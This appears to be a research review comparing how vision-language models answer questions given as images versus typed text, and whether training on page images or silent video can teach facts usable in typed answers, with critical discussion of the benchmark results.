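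Typed text usually gave the best results. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered 84.4% of MMLU questions correctly when they were typed and 77.0% when they were shown as images. Models may have memorised typed benchmark questions during training, so the researchers also wrote 150 new algebra puzzles that used only digits, a few letters and simple operators. The results on these were mixed. Six of the 15 models did better with the images, and the gap between the two formats was under five points for ten of the 15. The researchers still conclude from the puzzles that models are inherently better with typed text.

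A model can answer inconsistently across text and images even when images aren't harder for it. GPT-4o-mini scored between 61% and 65% on each of the three forms of the puzzles, but gave the same answer to all three only 39% of the time. Each question had only one fully typed version, so we can't tell from this experiment how often a small rewording of the text would also have changed the answer.

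*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, both as typed text and as images. The models transcribed the images almost perfectly, but the images influenced their answers differently from the typed text.

### Skipped reasoning

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of input. Three were typed text, a picture alone, and a picture with typed instructions. In the other two, the model first transcribed the picture, then solved the problem either in the same response or in a new one, where it was given only the transcription. The largest gaps were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the five kinds of input.

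| Model | Typed text | Picture alone | Picture, typed instructions | Own transcription, new response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |

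Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when it was given the problems only as images, and recovered all 63 when it worked from its own transcriptions. It could evidently read the problems and solve them, but not do both in one step.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues classified 4,195 wrong answers, using categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed and grouped. The most striking difference was in the length of the responses. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for pictures. One problem was to find how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a trail to reach a certain average speed. The model worked through the typed version and correctly answered 6 miles per hour, but answered only "12" when given the picture.

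Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors when the questions were given as text and 16.7% when they were given as images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The researchers infer that images suppress reasoning without impairing knowledge. The shares alone can't establish this, because if a model makes more errors overall and the share of factual errors stays the same, it also makes more factual errors. The researchers acknowledge that factual and reasoning errors were the hardest to tell apart.

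The prompts probably contributed to the short answers, because they told models how to mark the final answer but did not ask for any working. Lau and colleagues asked for reasoning and found a gap of under five points for the same Qwen3-VL-8B on a different set of mathematics problems. They also report that response length does not explain this gap. Most of the 63-point drop may therefore come from the model's brief answers to problems given as images, with a smaller loss that remains when it reasons at length.

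Some scores in the table probably reflect the prompt or the answer format rather than ability. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95% of the problems from a picture alone but only 4% when the instructions were in typed text. Pixtral solved 55% from its own transcriptions, so its 4% on the original text can't be a fair measure of its mathematical ability. Three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored zero when they had to transcribe and solve in the same response. But when van Sprang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B a similar instruction, it solved 93% of comparable problems.

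Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, instead attribute the gap mainly to poor reading. Their benchmark has 1,500 questions, some of which come with a separate photograph or diagram. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with typed questions and 52.3% with pictures of them. When PaddleOCR-VL, a character-recognition model, transcribed the pictures first, Qwen's score rose to 56.0%, recovering about half the gap. Tesseract, an older recognition program, made so many errors that the score fell to 33.2%. The gain with PaddleOCR-VL doesn't show that better reading was responsible, because transcription also turned the pictures into typed text. In Lau and colleagues' test, that was enough to remove the gap even though the model did its own reading.

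### Fonts, resolution and real documents

In Sun and colleagues' tests, switching fonts alone changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Van Sprang and colleagues had found differences of at most two points for most models. The choice of fonts is a more likely explanation for this disagreement than the choice of metric. Liu, Feng and colleagues found little difference between ordinary printed fonts, but a brush-script font cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMLU from 68.5% to 64.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy while Van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency, but Van Sprang and colleagues also used accuracy to compare fonts.

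Resolution matters more consistently, though not for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of van Sprang and colleagues' questions perfectly at 200 dots per inch but only 57.4% at 50, a resolution at which people could still read them. InternVL3-14B's results hardly changed. In Sun and colleagues' tests, most models' accuracy held steady until the resolution fell below about half the original, then dropped sharply.

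A model may also receive a smaller image than the one the researchers prepared. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured the smallest text that models could read in images of different sizes. Gemini Flash behaved as if the service shrank an image's longer side to about 1,300 pixels at the lowest resolution setting and 3,100–3,400 at the highest. This shrinking could make small print on a large scan unreadable, and a benchmark would count the resulting error as the model's failure to read.

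Surprisingly, most of the models van Sprang and colleagues tested in *Same Content, Different Answers* did better with coloured text than with black, and red and yellow often helped most. Several improved by more than 5%. However, the study assigned six colours in rotation to 1,085 questions, so each colour appeared on only about 180, and some of these gains could be chance.

Using more visual tokens for a picture does not guarantee a better answer. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens for questions that took about 160 tokens as text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the only model that scored higher with pictures while using fewer tokens. It did slightly better with low-resolution pictures, which averaged 104 visual tokens, than with typed questions, which averaged 142 tokens.

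Models often do as well with images of real documents as with typed text, or better. Sun and colleagues tested this with pages from scientific papers on the QASPER benchmark and screenshots of Wikipedia on SQuAD. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% on QASPER with typed papers and 77.3% with images of the original pages. On SQuAD, switching from typed text to screenshots lowered its score from 97.5% to 71.7% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 80.0% to 83.5%.

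The researchers attribute the QASPER gains to models having seen real documents in training. That can explain only part of the gains, because GPT-5.2 also scored 70.5% on artificial renderings of the papers. Most of its gain over typed text therefore didn't depend on the pages looking natural, and its score on typed text may have been low for some other reason. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) also found that page images beat extracted text on two document collections, but warns that extraction errors may explain part of the difference.

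### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The gap between text and image scores has narrowed in some model families but not in all. On *VISTA-Bench*, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 25.5 points lower when questions were given as images instead of text, and its successor scored 10.1 points lower. But the gap grew from 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 6.7 for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. It was 1.6 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and 11.7 for GPT-5.2.

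The size of the gap also depends on the test. GPT-5.2 lost 13.0 points on the text-only questions that Liu, Feng and colleagues drew from MMLU, but only 1.4 on the full MMLU in Sun and colleagues' tests. A model's gap therefore means little without knowing how the researchers rendered the text and prompted the model.

Lau and colleagues tested three more recent models in November 2026. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with typed text first, then with pictures.

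| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-it | 96.7% → 94.0% | 76.1% → 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% → 94.2% | 73.9% → 65.6% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9% → 93.8% | 82.0% → 77.8% |

The gaps on MATH-500 are small partly because the test has become easy for models, but Gemma's error rate still nearly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.0%. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, leaves more room for a difference, but it has only 198 questions, so Gemini's drop amounts to about eight answers. These scores also don't separate misread formulas from mistakes made after reading them correctly.

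The gap is usually larger when models have to recognise objects instead of words. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in MMLU questions, such as "cards", with pictures of the objects. All 42 models did worse, by 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Pictures of the printed words caused a much smaller drop, and adding blank images to the original text changed scores by at most one point. Most of the loss therefore came from difficulty recognising what the pictures showed.

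However, some of the pictures may have been ambiguous. People chose the intended word from a list for only about 90% of the pictures, and the average question contained 4.6 pictures. Hua and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions that a model could still answer when captions replaced the pictures.

Worked examples in the prompt do not remove the gap. *TwinICL* (2026) gave six models 16 examples of each task, and their accuracy was still 12 to 29 points lower with images than with text.

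### Training models to answer pictures as they answer text

Sun and colleagues tried to restore the missing reasoning through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. They collected Qwen3-VL-8B's correct worked solutions to typed GSM8K problems, then trained the model to produce the same solutions from pictures of the problems. The training used about 7,000 examples and took around two hours on one processor. Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 92.7% on pictures and from 93.6% to 94.1% on typed problems. For InternVL3-8B, the accuracy gap between typed and pictured problems on the same benchmark fell from 35.5 points to 0.2.

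The vision encoder stayed frozen in this version, so it must already have captured enough of the text for the language model to solve the problems. Training only the encoder also worked, but less well, reaching 85.3% accuracy on pictures.

Two other results suggest that the models mainly learned to write out their reasoning. When the researchers trained the encoder and language model together, including incorrect solutions lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points compared with using correct ones alone. Training on MMLU questions also cut Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on GSM8K from 62.9 points to 8.6, although the model had not been trained on GSM8K problems. The researchers did not test how much of the improvement they could have gotten by instructing the models to reason step by step.

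Lau and colleagues selected problems that a model solved as text but failed as pictures, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to the pictures. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on pictured MATH-500 problems from 70.9% to 82.4%. Most of that gain came from better mathematics in general, because training on typed versions of the same problems raised the picture score to 79.3%. Training on pictures added only 3.1 points beyond that, but it had a clearer advantage on MathVerse, a benchmark with real diagrams. The model scored 65.8% there after training on pictures, compared with 57.5% after training on typed problems.

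Part of the improvement came from how the trained model represented the pictures. When the researchers copied its internal vectors for the pictures into the original model, the original's score rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, close to its score on typed problems.

### Reading a picture and recalling it later

All these tests supply the picture with the question, so they can't show whether a model retains facts from its training images. A model could score equally well on typed and pictured problems and still be unable to describe Ostrel's flag without a photograph.

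The tests indicate how much text a model could read from its training images. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly transcribed about 97% of the clearly printed mathematics problems, so a printed sentence about the flag could teach it almost as much as a typed one, if training rewards using the sentence. But Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained when it was tested. A model that can't yet read would learn less from the same image early in training.

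Text in photographs is also harder to read than text on clean pages. Some training set-ups shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which could leave the name on a distant station sign only a few pixels high. Without a legible name or a caption, the model can't use the photograph to link the flag to Ostrel.

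## Training on pictures of pages, screenshots and slides

A photograph of Ostrel's flag and a printed sentence about the flag can contain the same fact. To get the word "heron" from the photograph, a model must recognise a white shape as a heron and find the word for it. The printed sentence already contains the word, so the model only has to read it. A sentence such as "The flag of Ostrel shows a white heron on a green field" also names the town before the bird, which is the order the model needs to answer the typed question.

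Models don't necessarily learn to answer text questions from writing shown in images. Li and colleagues taught models to draw jersey numbers and book titles, but the models could hardly ever state them. This result may not apply to pages, because a page usually also names the thing it describes, while a jersey shows only a number.

A model that can't yet read also learns little from pictures of pages. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that models gradually learned to recognise what images show from early in training, but became able to read text in images abruptly and much later. This is a reason to save pages for late in training, even though the earlier evidence on photographs slightly favoured introducing images early.

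### One scanned page in three pipelines

Only some of the three ways of training on a page, described earlier, let a text filter find the page's words. Suppose a developer has a scan of a guidebook page with the sentence about the flag and a small picture of the mayor's badge. The badge has an oak leaf on it, which the text doesn't mention.

If the developer first converts the page to text with a parser, a text filter can check the sentence before the model trains on it. The parser drops the oak leaf, and it may also garble equations and tables on a scientific page.

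A second option is to keep the page as an image and train the model to write text about it. If the target text is a transcription, a filter can find the sentence about the flag there. But the model can copy "heron" from the page, so this training, like questions about a photograph, rewards reading more than remembering. If the target is instead a short answer, such as the year the guidebook was printed, a text filter would have only the question and answer to check. The sentence about the flag would stay in the image, but this training would do little to make the model store it.

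The developer can also train the model to predict the page image itself, piece by piece. No stage of this pipeline has a typed version of the page, so a text filter has nothing to check unless the developer runs character recognition specifically for filtering. The model has to predict the part of the page showing "heron" from the parts before it, so it can't copy the word and is rewarded for remembering the sentence.

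### Language models that learn from pixels

Researchers have trained language models on pictures of text for several years. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, which draws all its text as an image and cuts the image into as many as 529 small square patches. According to *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023), training hides a quarter of the patches, in runs of up to six, and the model has to fill in the missing pixels. PIXEL was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, according to *Pixology* (2024). To fill a gap in a sentence, the model has to draw the letters of a word that fits, so predicting pixels can teach it about language.

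PIXEL could classify text but not write it. *PIXAR* (Tai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that writes by drawing one image patch after another. Its first version tended to produce blurred, noisy letters. An extra training stage made the letters easier to read and raised accuracy by 8.1 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The resulting accuracy was comparable to that of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

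These models are evidence that a network can learn language from pictures of writing, but not that it can use this knowledge to answer typed questions. They have no vocabulary of text tokens, so researchers have to render the questions as images too. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) comes a little closer. Its model takes pictures of Chinese characters as input and predicts the next character as a token. But every training example includes the correct next character as a token, so no information appears only in pictures.

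### How much writing a visual token can hold

Much of the recent work on page images aims instead to fit long documents into a prompt using fewer tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) trained a model to turn page images back into text. The model recovered the text with 97% precision when there were fewer than ten text tokens per visual token. At 20, accuracy fell to about 60%.

Such compression doesn't necessarily store anything in a language model's weights. *OpticalRAG* (2026) compresses the documents that a search system retrieves, but keeps both the vision encoder and the language model frozen. *Glyph* (2025) continues a model's pretraining on long texts drawn as images, but does so to help the model use documents in the prompt. The saving also doesn't require images. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes a text-only method that recovers 98% of the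 text at a compression ratio of 20 tokens to one.

The compression results give an idea of how much a model could learn from page images. Zhang and colleagues' scientific PDFs came to about 80 billion tokens as parsed text and about 20 billion as visual tokens. If their vision encoder preserved as much as the one in DeepSeek-OCR, nearly all the words would still be recoverable at this ratio of roughly four to one. But the encoders differ, and Zhang and colleagues shrank pages to a fixed maximum size, which could blur small print. Even when models can transcribe the words in an image, they may use them differently from words given as text, as *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* found for passages in the prompt.

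### Predicting the next piece of a page

Zhang and colleagues continued the pretraining of existing models. A frozen vision encoder turned each PDF page into a sequence of feature vectors. In the Qwen3.5 version, each vector covered a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers discarded blank blocks and ordered the rest from left to right and top to bottom. At each step, the language model received the blocks so far and predicted the vector of the next one.

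The loss is contrastive, meaning that the prediction has to be closer to the true next block than to other blocks in the same training batch. Let $\hat{u}_{i+1}$ be the prediction made at position $i$ and $u_{i+1}$ the true vector. The probability that the model assigns to block $j+1$, and the loss over $n$ predictions, are

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(\hat{u}_{i+1}, u_{j+1})/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\cos(\hat{u}_{i+1}, u_{k+1})/\tau\right)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_{ii}$$

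where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\tau$ is 0.07. Because $\tau$ is small, modest differences in similarity matter a lot. If the prediction has a similarity of 0.8 with the true block and 0.6 with a wrong one, the true block gets about 17 times the probability of the wrong one.

On the guidebook page, the block after "The flag of Ostrel shows a white" contains "heron". Learning to predict that block would strengthen the model's link from the printed name "Ostrel" to the printed word "heron". To answer the typed question, the model would also have to link the text tokens for "Ostrel" to those for "heron".

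The model can also lower this loss without learning a page's content. It might pick out the right block by its typeface or line spacing, especially if the other candidates come from different papers. The blocks also aren't always in reading order, since on a two-column page the sequence jumps between columns on every row. Zhang and colleagues observe that the method strongly encourages the model to learn how pages look and are laid out.

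Another version, which had to reconstruct the page's pixels, took about 1.4 times as long to train and did no better overall on text questions, so reproducing the exact appearance of a page seems to add little.

### Scores on typed questions

To compare page images with parsed text, Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of each of four models. Both versions trained on the same roughly 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. One also trained on text parsed from the scientific PDFs, and the other on images of the same pages. Both then went through the same fine-tuning, as did the starting model, and answered typed questions with no images.

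Each table cell gives the scores, in per cent, for the starting model, the version with parsed text and the version with page images, in that order. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro test science and other academic subjects, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very hard questions from many fields.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
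| Qwen 3.5 | 82.31 / 83.91 / 85.09 | 77.84 / 76.24 / 79.29 | 81.56 / 89.58 / 90.21 | 14.39 / 15.70 / 16.67 |
| Qwen 3 | 81.21 / 81.52 / 81.94 | 75.06 / 74.94 / 77.08 | 75.44 / 74.99 / 76.98 | 10.59 / 11.39 / 11.77 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 47.24 / 50.60 / 51.52 | 27.46 / 30.24 / 33.08 | 8.02 / 13.75 / 18.54 | 6.41 / 6.08 / 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.48 / 60.64 / 62.77 | 39.71 / 43.88 / 47.10 | 24.17 / 23.65 / 24.27 | 6.75 / 6.79 / 7.17 |

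The version trained on page images scored highest in all 16 comparisons. This is less conclusive than it looks because the four scores in each row come from the same training runs. If chance alone decided which version of each model scored higher, the page-image version would still score higher for all four models one time in 16.

Some of the leads are also small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 3.05-point lead of Qwen 3.5 trained on page images over the same model trained on parsed text is about six questions. Its lead over the starting model is about three questions. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the lead over parsed text is a fifth of a problem, averaged over 32 attempts. A second table in the paper, apparently for the same Qwen 3 model, shows page images leading by only 1.01 points on GPQA, compared with 2.14 in the main table.

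MMLU-Pro provides better evidence because it has about 12,000 questions. Qwen 3.5's lead of 1.18 points equals about 140 questions, and Llama 3.1's lead of 2.13 points equals about 250. Leads that large are unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, although another training run might still give a different result.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement over the starting model came from the pages, because the trained models also received an extra 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, which could have raised their scores. Comparing the two trained versions avoids this problem, but the parsed text may have done harm, since it left Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3 below their starting scores on GPQA. A third version trained only on the ordinary text would show whether the page images helped or merely avoided that harm.

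The gains from page images grew as training progressed. On GPQA, they eventually reached about twice the gain from parsed text, a ratio that matches the scores for Llama 3.2 Vision. But the amount of ordinary text also grew, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of the pages either.

Still, the most natural reading is that training on page images, without a typed version, can raise a model's scores on typed questions. All four models scored higher after training on page images than after training on parsed text. It would be odd if 80 billion tokens of scientific text had harmed every model enough to explain this gap, especially since training on parsed text raised most scores above those of the starting models.

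### Why page images might beat parsed text

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to figures, equations and layouts that parsing loses. *Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested this idea with a related method called MAPLE, which reconstructs page images. MAPLE's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was up to 40.2% higher, in relative terms, than that of text-only training.

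Most of the advantage disappeared, however, when the researchers matched the information in the page images and the text. On two hard mathematics tests, a small model trained on the matched images improved at nearly the same rate as one trained on the matched text. Images of real PDF pages produced the best final results. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping information that the parser lost, not from the image format itself.

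This is mildly encouraging for the guidebook page. If printed and typed versions of the same content are about equally useful in training, the model can presumably use some of what it learns from the image when it answers in text. But the evidence is weak because both tests were so hard for this model that its scores soon stopped improving. Training also included batches of ordinary text, as in the later study.

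In the same paper, the small model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 31.2% to 45.4% after training with MAPLE on 100 billion tokens of additional material from many subjects. But the results don't include a model trained on the same material as text, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the images.

On visually complex material, Zhang and colleagues' models benefited most clearly from training on page images when the question included a picture. Qwen 3.5 scored 61.80% on ChartQAPro, a test of reading charts, after training on page images and 56.42% after training on parsed text. Because the test supplies the chart, the higher score shows better chart reading but doesn't show that the model could recall a chart from its training pages.

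### Closer representations of pages and text

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on page images changed how Qwen 3.5 represents pages and text. They compared the model's internal vectors for the image and the parsed text of each of 100 pages from papers outside the training set.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the average image vector and the average text vector | 1.665 | 0.661 |
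| Average cosine similarity of an image and its text | 0.631 | 0.907 |
| Linear CKA (overall similarity of structure) | 0.657 | 0.745 |
| Agreement on the single nearest neighbour | 0.140 | 0.310 |
| Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours | 0.395 | 0.496 |

Agreement on the single nearest neighbour more than doubled, to about 30 times the chance level for 100 pairs. In a second test, the researchers measured how much each page image helped the model predict each of 100 texts. The correct text ranked first for 99% of the pages, compared with 64% for a model without this training.

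The increase in similarity is notable because the training never paired a page image with its text. But the vision encoder in the Qwen 3.5 version came from an existing vision-language model, so earlier training on images with text had probably already linked its features to words. The table also compares the model only with its original version, so some of the change could have come from training on the ordinary text.

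In MAPLE, the vectors for pieces of a page moved closer during training to the model's vectors for mathematical tokens, such as digits, operators and brackets. This suggests how the link might form. If the same happened with ordinary words, the vector for a picture of the word "heron" would become similar to the vector for the typed word, and knowledge about one could carry over to the other. As with photographs and captions, though, similar vectors don't show that the model has learned which bird is on Ostrel's flag.

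### Looking for specific facts

None of the four text benchmarks tests recall of a particular page. They mostly test reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step. If Qwen 3.5 had learned the answers to one extra MMLU-Pro question in every hundred from the page images, that would explain most of its lead over the version trained on parsed text, but so would a slight improvement in reasoning.

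Kulshreshtha and colleagues came closer to testing individual facts. They trained Qwen3-Omni on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then reworded some of the questions. They scored each reply by the share of the reference answer it contained in the right order.

After training on typed questions alone, the model scored 42.3% on the reworded questions when they were typed and 32.2% when they were printed in images. This drop is much smaller than the one for the edited facts described earlier, perhaps because the model had no old answers about the invented authors to revert to. The score gives credit for ordinary words, so 32.2% doesn't mean that the model had learned a third of the facts. *See the Text* (2025) points out that models rarely encounter instructions printed in images during pretraining. This unfamiliarity may explain part of both drops.

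The researchers then trained the model on typed, spoken and printed versions of each question. This raised the score to 57.5% on typed questions and 55.0% on printed ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with four text-only language models. They attached a vision encoder and a speech encoder to each one, and trained small connecting networks until the models could transcribe printed and spoken sentences. The models got an average of 3.7% of the characters wrong on printed sentences. The researchers then trained the models on all three versions of the questions, removed the encoders, and tested the models on typed questions. Scores were an average of 17.8 points higher than after training on typed questions only.

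Training that included printed images therefore improved weights that the model also uses to process typed questions. As in the editing experiment, however, no fact appeared only in an image. Much of the benefit may come from variety, since adding a single typed paraphrase of each question, with no images or speech, raised Qwen3-Omni's typed score from 42.3% to 54.6%.

A direct test would train a model to predict page images of the invented authors' biographies, with no typed version anywhere in the training data. A second model would train on typed biographies and a third on neither. Researchers would then ask all three models typed questions about the authors. None of these studies made that comparison, so it is unknown how many specific facts a model can learn from page images and use in typed answers.

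The test could also include slides and screenshots that combine writing with pictures. For example, a slide might have the title "The flag of Ostrel" and below it only a photograph of the flag, which shows a heron. The model could read the town's name, but it would have to recognise the bird and put it into words, as with any other photograph. Zhang and colleagues trained only on scientific documents, so they leave open whether their method would work on ordinary photographs or video.

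## Turning procedures seen in silent video into written instructions

A silent video shows only actions, while a printed page usually contains the words needed for a typed answer. Suppose cooks in Ostrel make a dumpling that no text describes. In a silent video, a cook spoons filling onto a round wrapper, wets the edge with a fingertip, folds the wrapper in half and presses seven pleats into the edge. The dumpling sits under a cloth before the cook steams it. The only text is the video's title, "Making Ostrel dumplings".

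If a user supplies this video and asks for a recipe, the model has to recognise and describe the actions. If the user only types "How do you make Ostrel dumplings?", the model has to recall the steps from its training videos. Nearly all research on instructional video tests description rather than recall.

### What silent video shows and hides

| Part of the procedure | Visible without sound | Usually hidden |
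|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Pale dough, chopped filling | The kind of flour, the seasoning |
| Amounts | About a spoonful of filling | How much salt is in it |
| Folding | The order of steps, the hand movements, the number of pleats | Why the cook wets the edge |
| Resting | The dumpling under a cloth | Whether the pause matters, and how long it lasts |
| Steaming | The steamer, the wrapper turning translucent | The time and temperature |

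A model can use knowledge from text, such as that water helps dough stick, to fill in some of what a silent video doesn't show. This makes the instructions more useful, but it also makes a plausible recipe poor evidence that the model learned anything from the video. The number of pleats in the dough is better evidence because the model can't get it from general knowledge of cooking.

Narration usually fills these gaps. *Multimodal Pretraining for Dense Video Captioning* (2020) reports an average of 78 spoken words per segment of about 29 seconds in HowTo100M, a collection of 1.2 million instructional YouTube videos. Some narration covers things that a camera could not show. In *Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible* (2026), a study of people following videos of physical tasks, participants valued spoken explanations, such as that a tourniquet may go over clothing. A silent demonstration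 can show a tourniquet over a sleeve, but not whether this is required or merely acceptable.

Pictures matter more for identifying actions. When *VIRA-Bench* (2026) removed the picture from tutoring videos but kept the full transcript, the four stronger models tested became 16 to 25 points less accurate at identifying the teacher's actions. So the video shows things that the speech leaves out, and a silent video can still convey a good deal of a procedure.

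### Describing cooking steps without the speech

YouCook2 is a standard dataset for step captioning, in which a model finds the steps in a video and writes a short instruction for each. According to *A Case Study on Combining ASR and Visual Features* (2019), it has 2,000 cooking videos covering 89 recipes, averaging 7.7 steps per video. In *End-to-end Dense Video Captioning as Sequence Generation* (2022), a model given only the speech transcript did about as well as one given both the transcript and the video, while a model given only the video did worse.

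This comparison probably exaggerates how much a model misses when it sees only silent video. *Streaming Dense Video Captioning* (2024) notes that YouCook2's annotators had speech transcripts to work from. The reference captions may therefore use the cook's own words, which would put a model without the transcript at a disadvantage even if it describes the action correctly.

*Demo-ICL* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. The researchers showed models the start of a video, such as someone heating oil for Mexican rice, and asked for the next step. They also gave the models a demonstration, either written instructions or a video of someone doing a similar task. They withheld subtitles throughout.

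Written instructions raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 24.2% to 45.0%, while video demonstrations raised it only from 25.2% to 25.6%. But the two were not equally helpful, because the written instructions came from the same video as the question, while the demonstration video showed a different performance of the procedure. People scored 80.4% with the video demonstrations, so the silent video contained enough information to answer most of the questions.

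A further test on a version of the researchers' own model, with 7 billion parameters, comes closer to isolating the loss from removing language.

| Demonstration supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Silent video of a similar task, 32 frames | 29.4% |
| The same, 128 frames | 30.4% |
| Silent clips of only the step needed | 35.8% |
| Silent copy of the video in the question | 38.6% |
| Transcripts and captions in place of the clips | 45.4% |

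The model did 9.6 points better with transcripts and captions than with silent clips of the step it needed. With 500 questions, that difference is about three times the standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. But the captions may have helped as much as the narration, because they describe the pictures in words. The 38.6% score is more informative, because the model missed the correct next action more often than not even though the silent video showed it. Much of the model's difficulty was therefore in recognising the action or finding the right moment.

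*SiLVR* (2025) also found that speech mattered more than pictures on general video questions. It converted both into text for a language model. Removing 50–75% of the speech text lowered performance by 11.4–20.7%, while removing the same share of the visual captions lowered it by 7.8–9.0%. These questions weren't about procedures, though, and captions may be more repetitive than speech.

*Chapter-Llama* (2025), which divides long videos into titled chapters, found that many videos without speech had on-screen text that models could read. Its results were worse, though still acceptable, when a video had neither speech nor on-screen text. A test of silent video therefore has to remove on-screen text, because otherwise it may measure how well the model reads.

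These cooking results may not apply to assembly. Someone writing instructions for building a shelf has less need to describe flavour or temperature, but may have to explain how tight a screw should be.

### Learning from a tutorial supplied with the question

Some benchmarks ask whether a model can use what a video teaches, and not just describe it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Video-MMMU*, collected 300 college-level lectures and worked problems. For each one, they asked about information in the video, the ideas it explained, and a new problem that required the same knowledge. They gave models the new problems both with and without the video and calculated

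$$\Delta_{\text{knowledge}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{100\% - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Human experts gained 33.1% and GPT-4o gained 15.6%. Working backwards from their final scores, the people improved from about 41% to 60% and GPT-4o from about 48% to 56%. GPT-4o thus started ahead and finished behind.

The gap in overall scores has since closed. Dong and colleagues list 83.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro across all three kinds of question, above the 74.4% that the human experts scored in the original study. The higher score doesn't show how much the newer model learned from the videos, because it may have known more beforehand. Lecture videos also show formulas and notes on the screen, so they are quite unlike a silent video of someone cooking.

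*SLVMBench* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skills. For each of its 2,261 questions, a video of someone doing a task is paused and the model is asked, for instance, what to do next or which tool to use. The models answered without a tutorial, immediately after one, and after a tutorial followed by unrelated videos, in recordings of up to two hours. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%.

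| Model | Frames | No tutorial | Immediately after | After unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One per second | 45.5% | 74.9% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 42.7% | 57.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 64 | 38.5% | 54.1% | 40.8% |
| video-SALMONN 2+ | 64 | 37.6% | 63.6% | 47.2% |
| video-SALMONN 2+ | 768 | 36.4% | 66.1% | 52.2% |

The first column shows how well models answer without being taught. The annotators tried to remove every question answerable by common sense, and all the videos dated from after January 2025. Every model in the table still scored well above 20%, either because it knew similar procedures or because the unfinished task gave clues.

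Yang and colleagues call sound a decisive factor because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which processes audio, kept much more of the tutorial's benefit than GPT-5.2, which received only pictures. But Gemini also received far more frames in long recordings, and Qwen3-Omni, which also processes audio, kept almost none of the benefit. To measure what narration contributes, researchers would have to test the same model on the same videos with the sound on and off. Scoring visible details, such as the next movement, separately from spoken ones, such as a setting, would then show which parts of a skill depend on speech.

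Even in the longest test, the model processes a recording that includes the tutorial before answering, although some models compress the recording along the way. The test therefore doesn't measure what a model can recall from its weights.

### Actions that fall between frames

A model usually receives a sample of a video's frames. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) describes a set-up that takes 16 frames from a clip of up to 120 seconds, or one every 7.5 seconds. If an action lasts $d$ seconds and the frames are $\Delta$ seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame catches it is

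$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right)$$

assuming the action is equally likely to start at any point between frames. Wetting the edge of the dumpling for two seconds gives a chance of 27%. With 64 frames spread over two hours, the chance is under 2%. The pleats are easier to learn about because they stay visible on the finished dumpling, whereas the wet fingertip leaves almost no trace.

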